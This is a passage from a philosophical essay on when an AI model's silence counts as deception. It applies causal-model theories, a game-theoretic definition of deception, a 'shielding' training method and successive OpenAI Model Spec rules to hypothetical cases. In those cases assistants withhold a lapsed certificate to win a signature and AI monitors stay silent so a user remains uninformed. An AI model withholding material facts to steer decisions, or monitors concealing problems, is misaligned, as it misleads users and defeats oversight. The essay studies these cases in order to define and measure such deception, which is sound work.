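Wright contrasts this with a 2025 case in which a Florida jury held both Tesla and a driver liable for a crash. The driver had bent down to find his phone, and the car let him override its automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. Wright argues that the crash depended on each failure, because either the driver or the car could have stopped in time. The case therefore has the same structure as the trusting user example, with no overdetermination. He adds that Tesla's failure to make the driver watch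 the road was a cause only if watching it would have led him to brake in time.

Cases involving information are probably closer to the rented car. In *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases* (1992), the legal scholar Fischer gives an example in which a manufacturer leaves a necessary instruction off a label, the buyer never reads the label, and a bystander gets hurt. Fischer says that such cases are common and that courts often fail to recognise them. They are also hard to prove, because someone has to guess whether the buyer would have read and followed the instruction.

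### Monitors that do not report

Suppose the user's company runs three AI monitors to check the documents she relies on. To avoid false alarms, the system alerts her only if at least two monitors report a problem. All three detect the lapse and none reports it. One report alone would not have triggered an alert, so each monitor has degree of responsibility 1/2. If the company had set the threshold at one, each would have had degree 1 for the same behaviour. If one monitor had reported while the threshold was two, each of the others would have had degree 1, because one more report would have triggered the alert.

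Here engineers can avoid some of the guesswork that worries Fischer, because the alert rule is written down and they can rerun the system with one monitor's report switched on. They would still have to guess how the user would have reacted to the alert.

It also matters why the monitors were silent. If they are instances of one model with the same flaw, the flaw passes the but-for test, and any two of the silences still form a joint cause under the modified definition. If two monitors merely copy the third, the third's silence is a cause by itself, because all three would have reported if it had. The two copying monitors' silences also form a joint cause, since their reports would have been enough for an alert. If the system needed all three reports, the copying monitors would no longer count as causes, just as the gang's followers don't. That result would help an engineer find the part to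 repair, but it would be a poor excuse for the copying monitors if they were agents that meant to keep the user uninformed.

Defining deception as intentionally causing a false belief leaves a gap here. Suppose the three monitors are independent, and each stays silent so that the user will sign. Under the modified definition of causation, no monitor's silence was a cause by itself, so none of them deceived her. One repair is to count being part of a cause as enough. Sartorio's principle suggests another, which is to ask whether each monitor was responsible for the lack of two reports.

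That repair works only if monitors can be responsible. Suppose the company replaces them with one monitor and a human reviewer, and the user gets a warning only if both report the lapse. The monitor stays silent, and the reviewer notices the lapse but doesn't bother to report it. If the monitor is a mechanism, Sartorio's account treats it like the stuck button, and the reviewer is to blame only for not trying. If the monitor is a moral agent that neglected its duty, the reviewer shares responsibility for the user's mistake, even though the reviewer behaved the same way in both cases.

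## Which default decides whether an AI system's silence is deception

Whether the silent monitors deceived the user depends on what they intended as well as what they caused. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition that covers both. The definition applies to structural causal games, which are structural equation models that include agents. Each variable represents chance, an agent's decision, or an agent's utility, which is a number for how well the agent does. An agent's policy determines what it decides given what it observes.

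On this definition, one agent deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

- The deceiver intentionally causes the other agent's decision.
- The other agent has a false belief about the claim.
- The deceiver does not believe the claim.

The first condition concerns a decision, so in the certificate case we must ask whether the assistant intentionally caused the user to sign. Asking about a decision avoids the objection that nothing causes a belief to persist.

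The definition identifies both beliefs and intentions by how an agent's behaviour would change. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false. Roughly, an agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome was its reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. The outcome was its reason if the agent would be willing to switch to the alternative, provided the outcome would happen anyway.

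### The weak signaller

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its own strength and either defends or retreats. The target sees that move but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the target does not attack, and another point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

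The signaller's best policy is always to defend. Seeing it defend then tells the target nothing, and since nine signallers in ten are strong, the target does best not to attack. It attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller's points are:

| Move | Target attacks only if the signaller retreats | Target never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

A weak signaller defends because defending gets it a payoff of 2 and retreating gets it 1. If the target were never going to attack, the signaller would retreat and get 3. So it defends to prevent an attack, which means it intentionally causes the target not to attack. The target also has a false belief, since it acts as though the signaller were strong and would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak.

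The remaining condition is that the signaller does not believe it is strong. Sahbane and colleagues write "weak" instead of "strong", apparently by mistake, but the condition is met either way. A signaller that defends whatever it observes does not act on its type, so by their test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak.

The same is true of an assistant that would keep quiet about any lapse, even if the lapse is in its records. Suppose another assistant missed the lapse but would have reported it if it had noticed. That assistant does believe the certificate is valid, so it is mistaken and not deceptive.

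### The reference policy

The alternative in the intention test is called the reference policy. In the war game, it is the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. For an assistant that keeps quiet, at least two reference policies are plausible. One is "always correct", which means telling the user about any false belief of hers that it notices. Another is "say nothing unasked", which means answering her questions truthfully and otherwise leaving her beliefs alone.

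Suppose training has given the assistant a single goal, that the user signs, and this goal is worth 2 points. The assistant says nothing about the lapse, the user signs, and the assistant gets 2 points.

The first comparison is with "always correct". If the assistant had corrected her, she would not have signed, and it would have got 0. If she had been going to sign anyway, it would have got 2 whether or not it corrected her, so it would have been willing to correct her. It therefore kept quiet to get her signature. The other two conditions also hold, so it deceived her.

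If the default is instead "say nothing unasked", the reference policy is also to stay silent, because she never asked about the certificate. Both policies earn 2, so getting her signature can't be a reason to prefer one to the other. On this comparison the assistant did not intentionally cause her to sign, so it did not deceive her.

The assistant, the user and the points are the same in both comparisons, so the reference policy works as a default. Deleting the colleague's email would still count as deception under "say nothing unasked", because a system following that policy would have left the email alone.

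The assistant's goals matter whichever reference policy we choose. Suppose another assistant gets 1 point for every message it doesn't send and nothing for signatures. It would lose a point by correcting the user even if she would sign after being corrected, so it did not keep quiet to get her signature. It did not deceive her, although it behaved exactly like the first assistant.

Sahbane and colleagues use the reference policy in a training method called shielding. The algorithm starts with a policy the designers know to be safe. It then finds the best-performing policy and checks it for deception in every possible situation, using the safe policy as the reference. If the new policy passes, it becomes the reference. In the war game and one other simple game, agents trained this way learned the best honest policy, while agents trained without any protection learned to deceive.

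They compared shielding with a method that removes the agent's ability to influence the target during training. The two methods worked equally well in the war game. In the other game, the signaller could gain only by influencing the target's bet on a number, so it learned nothing under the second method. An assistant trained with that method would have no incentive either to withhold the news about the certificate or to pass it on.

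Shielding has a different weakness when the problem is silence. If the designers' starting policy is "say nothing unasked", the shield will never reject an assistant for keeping quiet. Sahbane and colleagues list the need for a safe starting policy among their method's limitations, but for silence, choosing that policy already decides what counts as deception. The reference could also shift during training. An assistant might first learn to keep quiet for brevity, which would pass the check and make silence the new reference. If its developers later rewarded it for signatures, the check would find no difference between its silence and the reference.

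### Five sources for the default

Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering raises the same question. The user starts with the false belief both in the actual world and in the witness, the counterfactual world where the assistant corrects her. Which world is more normal therefore depends on whether it is more typical for the assistant to correct her or to keep quiet. If keeping quiet is more typical, the silence was not a cause. We can also use the typical behavior as the reference policy.

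There are at least five ways to decide what is typical. The simplest is to treat inaction as typical, which makes silence the default for every system. But this is hard to apply to AI assistants, because they are rarely idle. If the assistant writes a two-page summary of the supplier and leaves out the lapse, it has done something, and it is unclear what inaction would have been.

A second source is what similar systems usually do. A third is what the user expects, which could mean what she predicts or what she is entitled to expect. If it means what she predicts, a developer could lower the standard by warning in the terms of use that the assistant may not mention everything relevant.

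The duties of the system's role are a fourth source. They seem the closest to Barry's promise, but someone has to define the role. A supplier that provides the assistant may see it as a salesman, while the user sees it as her adviser.

The last source is the developer's published rules. Halpern and Hitchcock count as norms the policies that institutions adopt, such as a company's rule that employees need a doctor's note to miss work. A developer's rules for its models are similar, but a model may never have learned to follow them, whereas employees can read and follow their company's rule.

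The table applies these sources to three versions of the case. It assumes that the published rules forbid withholding important information and travel assistants don't usually comment on contracts. "Yes" means that the silence counts as a cause of the user's false belief and that the reference policy is to correct her. In that case, the silence was deceptive if the assistant kept quiet to get her signature.

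| Source of the default | Contracts assistant | Contracts assistant, when most such systems withhold | Travel assistant that found the lapse by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | No | No | No |
| What systems usually do | Yes | No | No |
| What the user predicts | Yes | Yes, unless she knows that most withhold | No |
| Duties of the role | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |

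Someone could use all five sources instead of choosing one, but would still need a way to combine them. On McGrath's account, the published rules alone would make the travel assistant's silence a cause. If the conflict instead makes the two worlds incomparable, as it might for Livengood's unreliable neighbour, the silence was not a cause.

### When most systems withhold

The statistical default has the perverse effect that an assistant can stop being deceptive because other assistants start withholding information. Suppose seven in ten contracts assistants report lapsed certificates. Reporting is then normal, so an assistant that keeps quiet about a lapse to get the user's signature deceives her. If several developers then find that silent assistants close more deals, and the share that report lapses falls to three in ten, the same assistant with the same goal no longer counts as deceptive.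 Each developer that trains its system to withhold lapses brings silence closer to being the norm, and once it is the norm, none of those systems counts as deceptive.

Halpern and Hitchcock recognise that people can confuse what is common with what is right. They point out that less than a hundred years ago, teachers often forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if using the left was wrong because most people used the right. This mistake could do more harm with AI systems, because a single update by a few developers can change what most systems do.

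A defender of the statistical default could compare the assistant with human contract advisers instead of other AI systems. If most advisers mention a lapsed certificate, an assistant's silence about it is abnormal no matter how many AI assistants stay silent. But the defender presumably prefers human advisers because they do what advisers ought to do, so the comparison still depends on the duties of the role. It is also unclear whether ordinary judgements follow the statistical default, since a group's habits made no significant difference in the pen studies by Sytsma and colleagues.

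### The listener's own defaults

Kornai's *Deception by default* discusses a different kind of default, one held by the person being misled. Halpern and Hitchcock define a default as an assumption people make when they have no further information, for example that a bird can fly. Kornai argues that a speaker can use such assumptions to deceive without saying anything false. In his main example, a company released a promotional video of its truck moving along a highway. The truck was rolling downhill, but the road looked level, so viewers assumed that the engine was moving it. The company later pointed out that it had never said the truck was moving under its own power.

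The general method is to choose a false conclusion and find something true or harmless that will lead the audience to infer it. An advertiser only has to show a cheerful pensioner saying that she feels much better today, and viewers will assume that she was ill and that the drug helped. Kornai argues that this takes the same skill as honest communication, since being brief requires knowing what listeners will fill in for themselves. Developers therefore can't remove the skill without making the system worse at talking to people.

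The truck video does not raise the problem of causation by absence, because showing the video produced the viewers' belief. Silence can also take advantage of a listener's assumption, but only if the listener expects to hear about problems. Suppose the user is 90% sure that the certificate is valid, and thinks that the assistant would mention a lapse four times out of five. When it says nothing, she should become about 98% sure:

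0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.98

If the user thinks the assistant never mentions lapses, its silence gives her no evidence and she should stay at 90%. Of the five sources, the user's prediction therefore has a special connection with her belief, because it affects both how we rank the possible worlds and how much she relies on the silence.

This partly explains why the statistical default can seem reasonable. If everyone knows that AI assistants for contracts withhold bad news, their silence misleads people less. But the statistical default also excuses the assistants when users haven't noticed that they started withholding it, and then the silence misleads people as much as before.

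### What developers publish

Published rules have the advantage that anyone can check them before a dispute arises. OpenAI's main rules for its models are in a document called the Model Spec. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* reports that the February 2025 version introduced the principle "Do not lie", which covered both untrue statements and "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". By that standard, both the contracts assistant and the travel assistant should have mentioned the lapse, because the rule doesn't depend on the system's job. Using a rule that mentions lying or deception to define deception may be circular, but this one also describes the behaviour it forbids.

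Kornai denies that anyone can formulate a ban on lies of omission, because endless facts might be relevant. A recipe can't begin by telling the cook to check the ingredients with a Geiger counter. This is a good argument against requiring the whole truth, but a weaker one against a ban on deliberately withholding something important. The writer of an ordinary recipe isn't withholding anything about radiation. If she knew an ingredient was radioactive, the ban would apply to her, and she would easily work out what to mention.

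How much a published rule requires also depends on who can override it. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists "Do not lie" among the user-level rules, which a user can explicitly set aside. So if a user tells the assistant to fix the formatting and make no other comments, its silence may not break the rule. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) said that customisation should never override any principle above the lowest level, "guideline". It encouraged developers who build on its models to follow the same practice but did not require it. A supplier that builds its own assistant on one of those models might therefore have more freedom to make it silent than OpenAI allows itself in ChatGPT.

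OpenAI has revised the document several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to the certificate because a request to prepare the contract for signing may rest on the false premise that the certificate is valid. The version published on 29 October 2026, which OpenAI describes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage asking the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to consequences she has overlooked. When appropriate, the model "can surface these considerations". The user would presumably not sign if she knew about the lapse, so the passage supports telling her. But "can"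 permits the model to tell her without requiring it, so a default based on this passage would be weaker than one based on the 2025 ban.

The new version also includes cases in which the model should disclose something. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one in which the model compares job offers using priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours. The model has to tell the user which priorities it is assuming so that she can correct them.

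In other cases the AI system should keep quiet. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who tells ChatGPT in one conversation that she is pregnant, and in another asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should mention only dietary restrictions. The causal-game definition also doesn't count this silence as deception, even with "always correct" as the reference policy. Her colleagues would probably agree to another restaurant either way, so they aren't acting on any belief about whether she is pregnant.

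The five sources overlap in the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec. One of its values, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model that followed this rule would have to consider the duties of its role, so the published rules no longer give an answer independent of those duties. The rules can also conflict with what systems usually do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

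Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with the Model Spec's rules of action. A default value is harder to get from a description of character than from a rule, because someone still has to judge whether an honest adviser would have mentioned the certificate, and two people who accept the same description could disagree about that.

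### Measuring what models withhold

To measure how often models deceive by silence, researchers must first choose a baseline. *SpecEval* (2025) used published specifications of how models should behave. It tested 16 models from six developers and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. That figure covers many kinds of behaviour, so it is not a rate of withholding, but the same method could test a rule about withholding.

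The choice of baseline could greatly change the result. Suppose a tester runs 200 conversations in which the model has evidence of a lapsed certificate and the user doesn't. The model doesn't mention the lapse in 30 of the 100 conversations where it works as a contracts assistant, and in 90 of the 100 where it books travel.

| Baseline | Silences that depart from it |
|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 |
| Duties of the role | 30 |
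| The 2025 rule against withholding | up to 120 |
| Usual behaviour, if most contracts assistants report lapses | 30 |
| Usual behaviour, if most contracts assistants withhold them | 0 |

The figure for the 2025 rule is an upper limit because the rule covers only deliberate withholding, and some of the silences counted may have been oversights. To find out whether the model kept quiet to get a signature, the tester could repeat the conversations with users who have already committed to signing. If the model then started mentioning the lapse, that would be evidence that it had kept quiet for that reason. If it stayed silent, it might have overlooked the lapse, tended to give short answers, or learned to keep quiet whether or not silence made any difference.

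## Whether a norm-based definition of deception is circular

If a published rule contained only the words "do not deceive", testers couldn't use it as a baseline for silence, because they would already need to know which silences deceive people. The same problem arises for anyone who defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief and also thinks that silences are causes only if they break a norm.

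The problem is clearest when no specific rule applies. Suppose the supplier's certificate is valid this time, but the user believes that the supplier makes its parts in a factory she once visited. The assistant knows that the supplier has sold the factory and now buys the parts from another firm. If the assistant told her this, she would believe it and not sign. It says nothing so that she will keep her false belief and sign. Nobody has promised to tell her about factories, and no job description, custom or published rule mentions them. The only norm that might require the assistant to speak is the general one against deceiving people.

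### The loop

In this case the assistant has the intention, the user's belief is false, and her keeping it depends on the silence. That leaves three claims:

1. The silence deceived the user if and only if it caused her to keep her false belief.
2. The silence caused her to keep it if and only if the silence broke a norm.
3. The silence broke a norm if and only if it deceived her.

Claim 1 comes from the definition of deception and claim 2 from the norm-based view of absences. Claim 3 holds because no other norm applies.

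Suppose the silence deceived her. Then it broke the norm against deceiving, so it was a cause, so it deceived her. Now suppose it did not deceive her. Then it broke no norm, so it was not a cause, so it did not deceive her. Both answers satisfy all three claims, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. Similarly, we can call the sentence "This sentence is true" either true or false without contradicting ourselves.

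Suppose instead that the supplier provides the assistant and has given it only one rule, to deceive customers about the factory. The silence then breaks a norm if and only if it does not deceive the user. Together with claims 1 and 2, this implies that the silence deceives her if and only if it doesn't, so neither answer is consistent.

The lapsed certificate case doesn't raise the circularity problem if the assistant's job is to report lapses. The assistant's silence then breaks a norm whether or not it is deceptive, so the silence counts as a cause. If the assistant also has the required intention, the silence is deception.

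### Identifying the norm first

Halpern and Hitchcock noticed the general difficulty when discussing the shortage of pens. Their analysis assumes that we can identify the relevant norms before deciding what caused what. The department's policy meets this requirement, because we can tell that Professor Smith broke it without knowing whether he caused the shortage. But we can't tell whether he broke the norm "don't cause problems" until we have decided whether he caused one. If that were the only rule, and only rule-breaking acts counted as causes, it would be consistent to say that Smith caused the problem, that the administrative assistant did, that both did, or that neither did.

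In their framework, whether the definition is circular also depends on how a modeller ranks worlds when no norm applies. Claim 2 assumes that silence is then more normal than speaking. If the modeller ranks them as equally normal, the world in which the assistant mentions the factory counts as a witness. The silence is then a cause even if it broke no norm, so it deceived her and the definition is no longer circular. But under the same ranking, the rival firm's director would also have deceived her if he knew about the sale and hoped she would regret signing.

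### The parallel worry about responsibility

Moral responsibility raises a similar worry. If people are responsible only for what they cause, and what they cause depends on norms, responsibility and causation seem to depend on each other.

McGrath accepts something like both halves of this. She makes causation by omission depend on norms, and she argues against Beebee that Barry's responsibility for the plant's death is linked to his omission being a cause of it. She admits that the link is hard to spell out, and she doesn't discuss whether it makes her account circular. It probably doesn't, because we can tell that Barry broke his promise before we ask what he caused or is responsible for.

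Fearnley argues that causation and morality depend on each other. She says the circle would be strong if moral facts depended wholly on causal facts and causal facts wholly on moral ones. Her view avoids this because causal facts also depend on other things, such as what would happen under an intervention. But a weaker circle might still be a problem, since causation could no longer be an independent basis for judging responsibility.

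She answers by checking whether the same kind of fact appears on both sides. In her account, responsibility for the result of an omission depends on what the omission caused and on how well that causal connection would hold if the surrounding conditions changed. What the omission caused depends partly on moral norms such as "keep your promises", which someone can break without being responsible for the result. For example, a new professor who couldn't be expected to know the department's rule about pens still breaks it by taking one, but he isn't responsible for the shortage.

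This example separates breaking a norm from being responsible, but it is less clear that causation depends on the former rather than the latter. A norm affects people's causal judgements less when the agent didn't know about it. If that is because people don't hold an ignorant agent responsible, then responsibility does influence their causal judgements.

Fearnley's check gives a worse result for deception. The norm against deceiving people is about deception, which the definition is meant to identify, so the same kind of fact appears on both sides of the definition. Her check also suggests repairing the definition by using other norms.

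### Rules that don't mention deception

A tester could count only norms that she can apply without first deciding what the silence caused or whether it was deceptive, such as "report lapsed certificates" or "report known safety defects." To identify a safety defect, she may have to judge whether one of the supplier's parts could cause an injury, but she can do that without asking how the assistant's silence affected the user's beliefs.

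Under these rules, the silence about the factory was not a cause and did not deceive the user. Yet the assistant had the same knowledge and purpose as an assistant that conceals a lapsed certificate to get a signature. The definition has a gap wherever the rules do, which gives developers a reason to write short lists of rules.

A broader rule, such as "Tell the user anything you know that would change her decision," would leave fewer gaps. It covers the factory case without mentioning causing or deceiving, but it also covers a competitor's confidential price that the assistant learned while working for another customer. The rule would therefore need exceptions, and justifying them by saying which silences are deceptive would make the definition circular. McGrath's standard that beliefs are supposed to be true is broader still, and would also cover the rival director.

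### Putting the definitions in levels

We can keep the norm against deception if we arrange the definitions in levels, so that each uses only what the lower levels have settled:

- **Level 0:** what the user believes, what the assistant intends, and what would have happened if it had spoken.
- **Level 1:** norms that refer only to facts at level 0 and to what people have promised or agreed.
- **Level 2:** which silences cause false beliefs, judged by the norms at level 1.
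- **Level 3:** which silences are deceptive.
- **Level 4:** the norm against deceiving people.

The norm at level 4 can't affect which silences count as causes at level 2, but it can affect later questions, such as whether the deception caused the user to lose money. Fearnley's reply about responsibility has a similar structure, because the norms that help determine what counts as a cause are not about responsibility.

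The silence about the factory breaks no norm at level 1, so it is not a cause at level 2 or deceptive at level 3, and it doesn't break the norm against deception at level 4. Repeating the process with that norm included changes nothing, because the silence hasn't broken it. The levels therefore leave the same gap as a list of independent rules. They also create a problem of their own. Many people would say that the assistant should mention the factory because keeping quiet would be deceptive, but under this arrangement that reason can't make a silence deceptive unless the silence already breaks another norm.

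### Requiring a duty instead of a cause

Another way to avoid the circularity is to drop causation from the definition when the deceiver only stays silent. An agent would then deceive someone by silence if and only if it had a duty to correct her false belief and kept quiet intending the belief to persist. Moore treats Pittwood, the gatekeeper at the railway crossing, in much the same way.

This definition handles the case of the three monitors better than the causal definition did. If each monitor had a duty to report the lapse and kept quiet so that the user would stay misinformed, each deceived her, even though no single report would have triggered an alert.

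The drawback is that a silence can now be deceptive without making any difference. An assistant that neglected its duty to warn a user would count as having deceived her even if she would have ignored every warning, though it seems more accurate to say that it tried to deceive her. Requiring her belief to depend on the silence would fix this, but it would excuse the monitors again. We would also need to decide whether deleting a colleague's email falls under the definition for silences or the one for actions.

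In the factory case, the answer depends on where the duty to speak comes from. If the assistant's only duty is not to deceive, the definition is again circular, in fewer steps. The silence was deceptive if and only if the assistant had a duty to speak, and it had that duty if and only if silence would be deceptive. If the duty to speak must come from something other than the duty not to deceive, the silence about the factory wasn't deceptive.

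### Accepting the circle

A circular definition can still be informative. McGrath uses causal notions in her account of causation by omission, and says it "does not purport to be reductive". She explains causation by omission partly through prevention and causation by events, and we can usually tell that watering would have prevented the plant's death before deciding whether Barry's omission caused it. A norm-based definition of deception has no similar starting point, so her account is only a partial precedent for it.

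Although the definition is circular, it still rules out saying that a silence deceived the user without being a cause, or that it was a cause without breaking a norm. It also settles every case in which the assistant lacked the required intention or broke a rule other than the one against deception.

The definition leaves the silence about the factory undecided, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to measure deception. If a test included 30 silences of this kind, testers who all followed the definition could report anywhere from 0 to 30 deceptions. They could agree on a policy for the undecided cases, but the definition gives them no basis for choosing one. Counting none of these cases would give the same results as the levels. Counting all of them would give the same results as a definition based on dependence and would again include the rival director.

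### Definitions that use dependence alone

If every silence that the false belief depends on is a cause, the definition isn't circular, because the equations contain no norms. By this definition, the assistant deceived her about the factory.

Additions to the definition can make it circular again. One might exclude the rival director by requiring that a deceiver owed the user the truth, but this is circular if the only reason he could owe it is that his silence would be deceptive. The choice of variables can also introduce circularity. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a model with no variable for lightning can't count lightning as a cause of the forest fire. If modellers include a variable for mentioning the factory only when they already think silence would be deceptive, they have decided the answer before using the model.

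The definition can also become circular through intention, because Sahbane and colleagues test intention against a reference policy, which in their games is the honest one. The games are simple enough to describe that policy without mentioning deception. It is harder to say which policy is honest in the factory case. The assistant deceived the user if the honest policy was to mention the sale, but not if it was to keep quiet, as the assistant did. If "honest" just means "not deceptive", both answers are again consistent.

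Their shielding method avoids circularity much as the levels do, because it checks each new policy against an earlier one. But the starting policy has no earlier one, so the designers have to judge it honest on some other ground.
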